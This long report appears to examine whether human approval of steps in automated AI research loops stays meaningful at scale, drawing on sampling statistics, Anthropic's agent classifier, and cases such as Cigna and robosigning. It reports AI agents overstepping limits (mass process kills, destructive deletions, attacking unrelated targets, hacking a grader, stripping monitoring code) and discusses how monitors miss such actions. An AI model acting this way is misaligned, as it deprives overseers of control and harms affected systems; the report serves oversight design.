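The 67% catch rate comes from an online game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands. They missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The 13.6% is the testers' catch rate in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. Both figures are only illustrations, because judging a command is a different task from judging an experiment.

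Catching at least one harmful step is much easier than stopping them all. If there are ten harmful steps in a day, even perfect reviewers let an average of 7.6 run because they check only a sample. But one catch can be enough to fix a recurring fault. If an agent keeps disabling a log because of a badly worded instruction, the laboratory can correct the instruction and search its records for other cases. On average, a perfect reviewer would find such a fault at about its fourth occurrence, while a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the harmful steps they check would find it at about its thirty-first.

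Reviewers get no second chance to stop an irreversible step. If an agent copies a model's weights to an outside server once, there is a 76% chance that nobody examines that step beforehand. Veterinary scientists face a similar problem when they try to show that a herd is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024), by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, describes the expected cost of error, which is the probability of missing an infection multiplied by the cost of missing it. By the same reasoning, a 76% chance of missing a wasteful experiment does little harm, but the same chance of missing a step that leads to a loss of control would be unacceptable to anyone who supports the red line.

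The formula also overestimates the chance of catching harm if reviewers share a blind spot. It assumes that each examined step gives them an independent chance to notice the harm, but reviewers who don't understand why a certain change is dangerous will be as likely to approve it the fiftieth time as the first.

A clear advantage of random selection is that nobody can predict which experiments will be checked. If people examined every fourth experiment, an agent that wanted to hide something could hide it in the other three. Unpredictable checks may also deter misconduct. If perfect reviewers checked a random quarter of experiments, an engineer who broke the rules in ten of them would have a 94% chance of being caught. It is less clear that this risk would deter an AI agent, which has no job to lose, and it can't prevent honest mistakes by engineers or agents.

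### What a clean record shows

Suppose reviewers examine 720 randomly chosen experiments and find nothing wrong. If the true share of harmful experiments is p, the chance of finding none in m reviews is (1 − p)^m, or roughly e^(−pm). This falls to 5% when pm is about 3. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the harmful share is therefore about

3/m.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 720 clean reviews the limit is 0.4%, or about 12 harmful experiments a day.

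Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a result to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients took part and for how long. If reviewers catch only a share s of the harmful experiments they examine, the limit rises to 3/(m × s). At a catch rate of 13.6%, a day on which reviewers find no harmful experiments could still include about 92. These figures are upper limits, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved problem look more common than it is.

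A longer record of clean reviews lowers the highest plausible share of harmful experiments. After 20 such days, perfect reviewers could conclude that fewer than one experiment a day is harmful. To show that fewer than one experiment in a million is harmful, they would need three million clean reviews, which would take about 16 years of working days. Meletis and colleagues note that only a perfect test of every animal could prove a population free of infection.

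Meletis and colleagues also stress that a surveillance programme must define a case before it starts. Reviewers would similarly need a clear definition of a harmful experiment. Otherwise, two of them could examine the same 720 experiments and disagree about whether the day included any harmful ones.

### Acceptance sampling in factories

Manufacturers have long decided whether to accept goods by examining a sample. *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, from the US standards institute NIST, traces today's methods to tables that the US Army and Navy drew up in the 1940s. An inspector takes a random sample from a lot (a batch of similar items) and counts the defective items in the sample. If the count is no higher than a set limit, called the acceptance number, the whole lot passes.

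Choosing a plan starts with the acceptable quality limit, the worst average defect rate that the buyer considers satisfactory. For a lot of 1,201 to 3,200 items, the usual sample is 125, according to the tables reproduced in QCADVISOR (2023). At a limit of 0.1%, the lot passes only if none of the 125 is defective.

If the example laboratory treated its 3,000 daily experiments as one lot, this plan would take its reviewers about 21 hours, or 17% of the time they have. Even with perfect reviewers, a day with one harmful experiment would pass 96% of the time, and a day with three would pass 88% of the time. It would take about 54 harmful experiments to bring the chance of passing down to 10%. The plan works as intended, because it is meant to keep the average quality of many lots acceptable, and the buyer agreed to tolerate a rate of three defects in 3,000.

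Some plans let a lot pass after the inspector has found defects. A US federal plan for food containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, starts with a sample of 228 containers. The lot passes if the sample has no defects and fails if it has three or more. If it has one or two, the inspector examines another 288 containers, and the lot passes if the two samples together have at most three defects. A buyer can accept a few dented cans, but a laboratory could hardly approve a day's work after finding three attempts to steal model weights in it.

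The tables also show why a method that works for defect rates can fail for rare harms. A lot of 30,000 items needs a sample of only 315, because the precision of an estimated rate depends mainly on the number of items inspected and very little on their share of the lot. But the chance of examining a single harmful step depends on that share. If the laboratory followed the tables and grew from 3,000 to 30,000 experiments a day, that chance would fall from 4% to 1%.

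Research loops also fit the method's assumptions poorly. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard, is meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. An automated loop alters its own process each time it keeps a change, and the laboratory may replace the agent with a newer model every few months. A clean record under the old agent is weak evidence that the new agent's changes will be sound.

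Factory sampling includes a useful response to bad results. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), an inspector who rejects two of five consecutive lots switches to stricter inspection. If stricter inspection continues for ten lots in a row, sampling should stop until the supplier acts to improve quality. A laboratory could likewise pause its automated research loops after repeated bad samples.

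Manufacturers treat dangerous defects differently. The 1963 standard lets the buyer demand that every unit be inspected for critical defects, those likely to endanger people or disable major equipment such as a ship. GD-OTS's *Q716 Sampling Procedures* (2020), an arms manufacturer's instructions to its suppliers, sets default limits of 0.40% for major features and 0.65% for minor ones, but requires inspection of all safety-critical features. The Department of Defense's 1989 edition adds that its sampling plans don't suit products whose defect rates can be as low as a few per million. By these standards, a laboratory could use sampling to control careless or wasteful experiments, but it should check every experiment for the harms that the red line is meant to prevent.

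Some of that checking can be automated. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, requires contractors to use automated screening or a fail-safe process for each critical feature, and to verify the screening by sampling. If a critical defect still turns up, the contractor must stop delivery of the affected units, find the cause and screen all available units.

### Choosing steps by risk

Anthropic's coding agent shows how a laboratory might decide which steps need a closer look. In auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, the system sorts actions by what they can affect and how easily a person can undo them:

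1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do any that the user's settings specifically allow.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because people can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data elsewhere, switching off logs, and changing the agent's own permissions.

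In Karpathy's loop, an edit to `train.py` would go ahead without a check, but the classifier would check the command that runs the file. That command may look the same in every experiment, so it helps that Anthropic instructs the classifier to also judge what the agent wrote in the file.

However, a change's reversibility and reach predict accidental damage better than they predict dangerous self-improvement. A change to `train.py` that makes a small model slightly better at deceiving its testers affects one file, and a person can undo it in seconds. It counts as harmless under Anthropic's criteria, even though a larger model might later inherit the change. To enforce the red line, a laboratory would need further criteria, such as whether an edit changes the goals the model learns or how people test and monitor it.

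It is hard to know which criteria would work. Vets can test the herds most likely to carry an infection because they know the risk factors from past outbreaks. Meletis and colleagues point out that testing a population without the disease produces only true negatives and false alarms, which reveal almost nothing about those factors. A laboratory that has never seen a dangerous self-improvement likewise has almost no evidence about which changes are most likely to be dangerous.

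A good selection rule still helps a great deal. If the 720 reviewed experiments included 90% of the harmful ones, perfect reviewers would stop 90% of the harm, compared with 24% if the experiments were chosen at random. But if the laboratory misjudged what was dangerous and the selection included only 10% of the harmful experiments, random selection would stop more harm.

Reviewers can protect against this mistake by also checking some experiments at random. For example, they could examine the 600 experiments with the highest risk scores and 120 chosen at random from the other 2,400. If perfect reviewers found no harmful experiments in the 120, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 60 harmful experiments a day among the 2,400. After 20 days of finding none, the limit would be three a day. The random sample catches few harmful experiments by itself, but it can reveal that the selection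 rule is missing a common kind of harm.

### Load caps and automated screening

A laboratory can protect its reviewers' attention by capping how many requests each of them handles in a day. It then has to decide what happens to flagged steps above the cap. If those steps wait for review, people still decide on every flagged step, but the research loop slows down. If they run without review, the cap still protects the reviewers' attention but lets through steps that the filter flagged as dangerous.

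False alarms can use up most of a cap. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and the fast first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. At the example laboratory, which runs about 15,000 commands a day, that rate would produce 1,275 false alarms, or 64 per reviewer, while Turan's illustrative reviewer starts to tire after 25. Anthropic's second stage reasons more carefully about the flagged actions and cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4%, which would mean 60 a day, or three per reviewer.

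But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions that the first had flagged. In the 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, a small sample, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, the share also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%. A laboratory that adjusts its filter to match how much its reviewers can check will let more harmful steps run before a person sees them.

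Anthropic also limits how many times the filter can block an agent. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If nobody is available, as in an unattended run, the process ends. The limit stops an agent that repeatedly attempts something dangerous, without requiring a reviewer to judge each attempt.

Automated screening's main advantage is that it can cover every step. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of running programs, and it queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A random sample of 24% of steps would have missed any one of those commands about three times in four.

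A laboratory would need to repeat its tests with planted cases after every update to its screening software, because updates can change the catch rate. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic dangerous actions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

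Screening for subtler faults is less reliable. Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, though it may well do better on bugs that are easier to spot. If harmful changes were as hard to catch as those bugs, and people reviewed only what the tool flagged, about two thirds of the harmful changes would never reach a person. If the tool flagged few changes, reviewers could spend most of their time on a random 24% of the unflagged ones. They would then examine about half of the harmful changes in total.

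### Whether clearance by a machine is human approval

Under automated screening, most steps run because software found nothing wrong with them. Whether those steps have human approval is open to dispute.

One argument that people still approve the steps is that they chose the screening rules, can change them, and can stop the agents at any time. Anthropic's users, for example, can specify which systems the classifier should treat as trusted and what it should block. On this view, people have made one careful decision about a class of steps instead of thousands of hurried ones. This may also be safer, since Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its testers did. The military standard accepts automated screening for critical defects, which suggests that a machine's check can be good enough even when lives are at stake.

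The objection is that such approval is not explicit. Anthropic calls the classifier a "substitute for a human approver", which implies that the human approver is absent. The classifier is an AI model, so in a research loop one AI system would be clearing another's changes to AI systems. Industry also distinguishes passing a check from getting the buyer's approval. In the Department of Defense's 1989 edition, "accept" refers only to the contractor's use of the sampling plan, and the government decides separately whether to accept the product.

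The classifier's mistakes strengthen this objection. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. It was therefore weakest at judging whether a person had approved the step, as the red line requires.

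Counting a machine's clearance as human approval is easier to justify when the machine applies a fixed test than when a model makes a judgment. A person who approves every edit that changes only `train.py` and opens no network connection can tell in advance which edits will pass, though not what they will do to the model being trained. Nobody can predict in the same way what a classifier will conclude from a long record of an agent's actions. If a step runs because a classifier cleared it, recording it as explicitly approved by a person would be misleading.

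## When approval of each step becomes blanket authorization

Suppose a laboratory's log shows that an engineer approved an experiment at 14:02. This counts as approval if the engineer read the change, had the power to refuse it and decided to let it run. If they clicked without looking, the approval was nominal. Or the engineer may have decided weeks ago that all experiments of this kind could run, and the software has filled in their name ever since. If that decision set no real limits on what could run or for how long, it was a blanket authorization.

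Considered approval, blanket authorization and nominal approval all produce the same log entry, but only the first is explicit approval of the individual experiment in the ordinary sense. A blanket authorization may still be a careful decision, and a laboratory can adopt one openly. Nominal approval is worse in one respect, because an inspector who reads the log will wrongly believe a person checked the experiment.

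### Tests for telling them apart

| Test | Considered approval | Nominal approval | Blanket authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Longer for harder steps | Seconds, however hard the step | None for single steps |
| Refusals and edits | Some, especially for risky steps | Almost none | None, because nobody sees the steps |
| What the approver saw | The change and what it will affect | A prompt, a batch or a signature line | A description of a class of steps |
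| Power to refuse | Real, and the work waits | Exists only on paper | Real once, then only by revoking the permission |
| Scope and duration | One step | One step, according to the record | An open-ended class, often with no end date |

A short decision time is suspicious but not conclusive. A reviewer can properly take one second to approve a command that lists files, and a prompt left open over lunch will show a decision time of an hour. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at how the times change. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, the reviewer may have stopped thinking critically. Another warning sign is a reviewer who doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

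Refusals are hard to interpret when nearly all requests are harmless, so planted cases are a better measure. Edits are also useful evidence, because a reviewer who corrects a proposal has evidently read at least part of it.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) classifies banks' AI agents partly by how people review their actions. At the autonomy level called T2, an agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action and sees which specific resource it will affect. At the next level, T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. To claim T2, a bank needs logs showing that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the logs show consistently reflexive acceptance, the agent counts as T3, even if the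 bank's software requires approval.

By the same rule, a laboratory whose reviewers click through every experiment would count as one without per-step approval. That seems right, and it would mean that approvals given without review count for nothing. But nobody yet knows where to set the thresholds. Hsu and colleagues write that they need validation in the field, and that it is an open question which patterns in approval logs indicate careful review. Even an independent assessor would need the logs that the laboratory itself produces, and a laboratory that wanted to look careful could tell reviewers to wait thirty seconds before each click and to reject a few harmless requests a day.

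### Standing permissions in coding tools

Users of coding agents can go from reviewing each request to giving blanket authorization in an afternoon. Suppose an agent asks to run a Python script that tests its work, and the user reads the script and approves it. By the tenth similar request, the user approves without reading, and after the twentieth, they write a rule that lets any Python command run. The user is thinking only of tests, but the rule covers every Python program the agent writes, including any that delete files or send data elsewhere.

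Anthropic's figures for June 2026 suggest that blanket authorization is common. Among active users who run Claude Code from the command line, 49.5% had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python or Node, which run whatever code they are given, and Anthropic regards these rules as essentially equivalent to allowing any command. Nearly everyone who had written a rule had therefore permitted almost any code to run. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

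Other users avoided the prompts without writing a rule. In total, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

Not all of these figures describe blanket authorization. The 62% includes people who did this only once, and someone who clicks "don't ask again" for one harmless command may have given only a narrow permission. Some sessions with prompts off presumably run on isolated machines where an agent can do little damage. The interpreter rules are stronger evidence of blanket authorization, because users wrote them by hand and they permit almost anything.

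A rule can also permit more than it appears to. In Karpathy's loop, a rule that allows only the command for running `train.py` permits every experiment.

Users who replace approval prompts with standing rules may not lose much safety, since Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command late in a long session. By that point the prompts have almost stopped working as a check, and a standing rule accurately records in the settings file what the user has permitted. But a tired user can take a break and start reading the prompts again only if they still appear.

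Anthropic's auto mode ignores the broadest of these permission rules, even though users explicitly set them, because they would let commands skip its classifier. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Insurance claims rejected in batches

People gave nominal approvals long before AI agents existed. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In an investigation with The Capitol Forum, the news organisation ProPublica obtained internal documents showing that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

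According to former employees, software flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match an accepted diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. The 1.2 seconds is probably the time spent on batches divided by the number of claims, rather than the time a doctor spent looking at each one. At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 rejections took about 100 hours. One doctor signed 121,000 of them.

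Cigna disputes this account. It describes a simple process that matches billing codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and is used only after the patient has been treated. It pays 94% of these claims automatically and says its medical directors review those whose codes don't match. Its statement gives no figure for how long a review takes.

Cigna's internal dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve expensive treatment in advance, according to a later investigation reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Some of the company's doctors objected that they could not do a good job in four minutes. Even at that speed, the 300,000 rejections would have taken 20,000 hours, or nearly sixty doctors working full time for the two months. The former executive who created the system told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection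 by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

If ProPublica's documents are accurate, the doctors' signatures were nominal, but people at Cigna had carefully considered the policy behind them. They had drawn up the list of diagnoses that justify each procedure. Before adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, the company estimated that the change would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. Software applied these general rules, and a doctor's signature made each result look like an individual medical judgment. A laboratory would have much the same arrangement if a filter cleared its experiments and an engineer accepted them fifty at a time.

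### Foreclosure affidavits

In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, lenders must go to court to foreclose on a home. After the 2008 financial crisis, they often supported their cases with affidavits in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the debt. In autumn 2010, allegations emerged that employees were signing thousands of affidavits without checking them, a practice that became known as robosigning.

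Some Wells Fargo employees admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day, according to *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), an investigation by the US housing department's Office of Inspector General. At that rate, an eight-hour day allows 48 seconds per document, far more than Cigna's doctors reportedly took. But most signers checked only that their own name was correct, so the extra time did little good. The example laboratory's reviewers would have about 29 seconds per command if they had to approve every one.

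Signers told Wells Fargo's management that they could not handle the workload. In March 2008, management responded by cutting the time allowed for processing from 5–7 days to 1–2. Documents arrived at nine in the morning and had to be signed by noon, and an email encouraged staff to set aside 30 minutes a day for signing. They often signed more than 100 documents in a morning. If they did so in 30 minutes, they spent less than 18 seconds on each.

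One manager wanted to find out how many people the job needed, so she and her staff began a two-week trial of reading and verifying each affidavit before signing it. Within days, the backlog was so large that senior management noticed, and she was told to stop the trial and go back to signing without verification. Her staff had the formal power to refuse a signature but could not use it in practice.

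Other banks had similar practices. In *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), the same watchdog cites a team leader at Ally Financial who testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month. The monthly figure is best read as an upper limit, because 400 a day comes to about 8,400 in a month with 21 working days, and testimony excerpts published by ProPublica give 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, possibly 10,000. A Chase employee testified that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". An engineer who approves an experiment because an AI reviewer has read it is in a similar position.

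The five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages, including these three, agreed to a $25 billion settlement in 2012. It required that signers base affidavits on their own review of reliable evidence and that banks train them to do so. Wells Fargo had introduced training and new procedures in October 2010, but the watchdog doubted that they were adequate, because signers could check the figures against a computer screen that compiled them rather than against the underlying records.

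### Openly adopted programme approval: Section 702

Cigna and the banks presented general practices as individual decisions, whereas the US government openly relies on general approval for surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Intelligence agencies can collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a warrant for each target. A special court approves the programme's rules instead. A federal court described this as "programmatic pre-clearance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*.

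Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report by the news site anoni.net. If a judge needed an hour for each target and had 1,500 hours a year for the work, approving each target individually would take about 230 judges.

The yearly approval is substantive, judging by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which the board's staff wrote and the board has not voted on. Each year the government submits its procedures for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting Americans' information. The court reviews them alongside each agency's compliance record, hears arguments from an independent adviser, and has often required changes. The approval covers four subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons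 proliferation and the international drug trade. By the tests above, the court gives considered approval to a programme, though not to any single target.

The rules don't limit the number of targets, which rose from 106,469 in 2016 to 204,968 in 2019, according to *Testimony in Support of Increased Transparency and Reform of FISA Surveillance* by POGO, a government watchdog group. The number has now more than tripled since 2016, although the court has reviewed the programme every year. Collection has also continued past the end of the law behind the programme, which lapsed on 12 June 2026. It relies on an approval that the court gave in March and could go on until March 2027.

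The court's approval also did not ensure that agencies followed the rules. The collected data includes messages between foreign targets and Americans, and the FBI can search it for information about particular Americans if it has a proper justification. For years, many searches broke this rule. Between 2019 and 2021, Justice Department reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches that were run in batches, with one justification covering many search terms.

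The FBI and Congress responded by moving towards per-step approval. Staff must now opt in to include Section 702 data in a search. For each search about an American, they must write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. An FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer check the search afterwards. Repeated violations lead to escalating consequences, and compliance affects field office leaders' bonuses and promotion prospects.

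| Year | FBI search terms about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

In the year after Congress passed the new rules in April 2024, 98.66% of these FBI searches complied with them, so an organisation can move from loose permission to individual approval. But the approval process now handles only about 30 searches per working day across the whole FBI, and more than half of the decline in searches came before every search needed approval. Nobody has systematically studied the causes of the decline. The Justice Department suggested that the paperwork, constant audits and fear of punishment may also discourage justified searches. It has anecdotal reports that some staff read through the data by hand instead, which doesn't require approval but takes much longer.

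The figures may also be incomplete. The Brennan Center (2026), an advocacy group critical of the programme, testified that one of the FBI's search methods had bypassed the approval, recording and audit requirements, so nobody knows the true number of searches or violations. The oversight board's staff think that what appears to be the same method, a filter function, probably posed minimal privacy risk because its results would mostly have overlapped with those of an earlier search. Either way, a laboratory that requires approval for experiments would need to make sure that agents can't avoid it by calling the same work something else.

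### Whether the slide is inevitable

The argument that per-step approval must decay at high volume rests mainly on incentives. If reviewers read carefully, the queue grows and managers notice within days, but if they stop reading, the queue shrinks and the records look the same. Because nearly all steps are harmless, careless approval rarely has visible consequences, and a manager under pressure sees careful review mostly as a delay. Roughly the same thing happened at Wells Fargo.

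Reviewers can become less careful even when they act in good faith. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, they check less as the queue grows because that is the best use of their time. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success in training, agents might learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people approve easily.

But high volume alone doesn't make approval meaningless. Google's developers kept up with reviewing changes because every new author was also a new reviewer. Wells Fargo had far more work than its signers could do properly, and documents moved forward once signed, whether or not anyone had read them. These cases may also make the decay of approval look more common than it is, since investigators and journalists rarely write about approval systems that work.

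An organisation can also use software to block any experiment that lacks a decision, so that work waits when reviewers fall behind. That alone would put reviewers under even more pressure to approve requests quickly and release the waiting work, so the laboratory would also need to cap how many decisions each reviewer can make. With a cap of 36 a day in the example laboratory, extra requests would wait, and reviewers would have no reason to rush.

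Penalties for careless approval can help if they come soon enough. The banks' settlement came years after the practice began, while staff had a deadline at noon every day. But once the signing became public, three of the five banks said they had temporarily halted foreclosures or evictions while they reviewed their processes. Even large businesses can delay unreviewed work when the consequences of letting it go ahead are serious enough.

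Four conditions seem to decide whether approvals stay real:

- A step without a decision waits. If it runs anyway, reviewers can fall behind without anyone having to slow the agents down.
- The people whom the delay hurts cannot waive the check. Many Claude Code users could turn off the prompts that interrupted them, while an FBI analyst normally cannot search for an American without someone else's approval.
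- Someone outside the team measures the quality of review, for example with planted cases. Otherwise, the only visible measure is speed.
- The organisation controls how many requests arrive, as a laboratory does and an insurer does not.

A laboratory meets the last condition more easily than the banks or Cigna did, so approval there need not become blanket authorization. But the other three conditions need rules that managers can't relax when a deadline approaches. Careful review of every experiment would reduce the number of experiments the example laboratory runs by three quarters, and a company competing with others is unlikely to accept that for long unless someone outside the company enforces the rule.

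## Approving plans, batches and promotions, or slowing the loop

A laboratory that wants every approval to be a real decision can ask its reviewers for fewer decisions or run fewer experiments. If it asks for fewer decisions, each one has to cover more work. Reviewers could decide before the loop starts, after it has found some improvements, or just before the laboratory applies those improvements to a larger model.

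### What a bounded authorization contains

A bounded authorization is one decision that permits a stated set of future steps within limits on scope, computing power and time. For Karpathy's loop, running on ten machines for five days, it might have these terms:

| Term | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve the small model's score after five minutes of training | People who read the kept changes |
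| Files and data | Edit `train.py` and read the prepared data; no passwords, and no network access for the training code | File permissions on an isolated machine |
| Agent | One named model, which may not start other agents | The program that launches the loop |
| Computing budget | 1,200 processor-hours | The scheduler that assigns the machines |
| Success measure | Validation bits per byte, from an unchanged `prepare.py` | An automatic check of the file before each run |
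| Expiry | Five days after the start | The scheduler |

The processor-hour budget matters if someone adds machines. Ten machines use 1,200 processor-hours in exactly five days, but with ten more, the hours would run out after two and a half days.

Some events should stop the loop early, however much time and budget remain:

- The agent tries to edit the scoring program, open a network connection or change its own permissions.
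- Part of the log is missing.
- The score improves far more than any earlier change improved it.
- The total improvement since the last human decision passes a set limit.
- Someone replaces the agent with a newer model.

A person should look at any very large jump in the score, because it may be a breakthrough or a flaw in the test. The permission also ends when the agent is replaced, because the approver judged the risks of the old one. Little work is lost if these stops are rare. If one loop stops at midnight and nobody looks at it until nine, the laboratory loses 108 experiments, less than 4% of a day's work.

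One approval would cover 14,400 experiments, so it deserves far more than ten minutes of review. Two reviewers spending a full day on it would use 12 of the laboratory's 600 weekly review hours. People may also judge plans more critically than single requests, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts.

The Beijing statement concerns what a system is able to do, so written limits are not enough. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a design in which the limits don't depend on agents choosing to follow them. Developers list the agents, tools and data sources in a system, the points where work pauses for human approval, and how far the agents may alter the system itself. Separate software between the agents and whatever they use enforces this "behavioral envelope". The limit on alterations matters for research loops because an agent that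 can start other agents can multiply the work done under one approval.

Software can enforce every term in the table except the purpose. It can confirm that an agent edited only `train.py`, but not that the edit served the approved aim and nothing else. A five-day authorization also becomes open-ended if an engineer extends it every Friday without reading what the agents did. The loop should therefore stop when the permission expires unless someone renews it, and that person should be able to explain the main changes since the last renewal.

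### Approving the changes that the loop keeps

At Karpathy's rate of one in 35, the example laboratory keeps about 86 changes a day. Reviewing each for 30 minutes instead of ten would take 43 of the 120 available review hours. Each reviewer would handle four or five changes a day, so fatigue should be much less of a problem.

If the 20 reviewers worked in shifts, five would be on duty at any time and each would be busy for little more than a third of their shift, so requests would rarely wait. A loop that stopped for every kept change would run for 175 minutes, then pause for 30, making it about 15% slower.

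Most laboratories would probably prefer to let the loops run overnight and review the results as a batch. One reviewer could spend about four hours each morning on the eight or nine changes from a single loop. The reviewer should be able to refuse changes individually. If each change has a 5% chance of deserving refusal, a batch of nine has a 37% chance of containing at least one that does. A reviewer who could only accept or reject the whole batch would often have to throw out eight good changes to stop a bad one, and would be strongly tempted to let the bad one through.

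Refusing a single change has a downside too. If the reviewer refuses the third of nine changes, the six after it were built on code that is no longer allowed. Retesting those six takes half an hour of machine time, but the agent also chose about 180 later experiments with the refused change in place, and some of those will be useless.

This arrangement suits the example laboratory but doesn't scale to a large company. Using all 120 review hours, reviewers could cover 240 kept changes a day, the output of about 28 machines. A company running the same loop on 1,000 machines would need more than 700 reviewers.

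### What reviewers of kept changes miss

About 2,914 of the 3,000 experiments end in a discarded edit that no reviewer sees. A discarded experiment can still do harm while it runs, for example by sending data out or attacking another computer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. Reviewing the finished work would have been too late to prevent the attacks. Agents that succeeded in hacking the grader in a research loop could also determine which changes reviewers see.

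The limits in a bounded authorization are the main protection here, because they apply to every experiment, including the discarded ones. The laboratory also has 77 review hours left after reviewing the kept changes. At ten minutes each, that is enough to check a random sample of 462 discarded experiments, or about 16% of them.

Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose one edit saves recent training text in a temporary folder so that the program restarts faster, and an edit a day later copies that folder to shared storage. Together they put restricted data where other people can read it. A day's 86 changes form 3,655 pairs, and reviewing each pair for half an hour would take more than 1,800 hours. Reviewers can't count on noticing the important combinations either. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*,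 Karpathy's agent found adjustments that interact in ways a person easily overlooks. Finding them improved the score, but interactions that are easy to overlook are a problem for anyone checking the same edits for harm.

The work can also drift while staying within its approved purpose. Monitoring code slows training slightly, so an agent told to speed up training has a reason to remove it bit by bit. Each removal fits the purpose, and a reviewer who compares each version only with the one before may never object. Small speed gains can also add up without a reviewer objecting. Ten rounds like Karpathy's, each making training 11% faster, would make it 2.8 times as fast, although real gains would probably shrink from round to round. A limit on the total gain since the last human decision would prevent this; a 25% limit, for example, would stop the loop during the third round.

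### Approving promotions to larger models

Under promotion approval, a person would have to approve each change before it moved to a larger model, so the human contribution that Karpathy calls optional would become mandatory.

With 20 changes in each promotion, the example laboratory would decide on about four promotions a day. If it spent the same 43 hours on them, each would get ten hours of review. Reviewers could read the combined code as one program, which gives them a better chance of finding the copied folder than reading the two edits on different days. Automated tests could also check all 190 pairs among the 20 changes in about 16 hours on one processor, but they reveal only effects that the score or another automatic check can measure.

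Delay and sheer numbers are also less of a problem here, since larger models take longer to train and use far more computing power.

But promotion review comes after the loop has run hundreds of experiments for each promotion, when any harm they did has already happened. A person approving the training of a larger model also cannot yet know how that model will behave, so someone must make a second decision after training about what it may be used for. For recursive self-improvement, the most important use is as the agent that runs the next round of research.

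### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI (Amodei, 2026). One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, by which he means AI models building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Models cannot do this yet, but he thinks they may be able to in the near future and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

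Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later extend the period substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Each new model speeds up work on the next one, and the wait delays that speedup.

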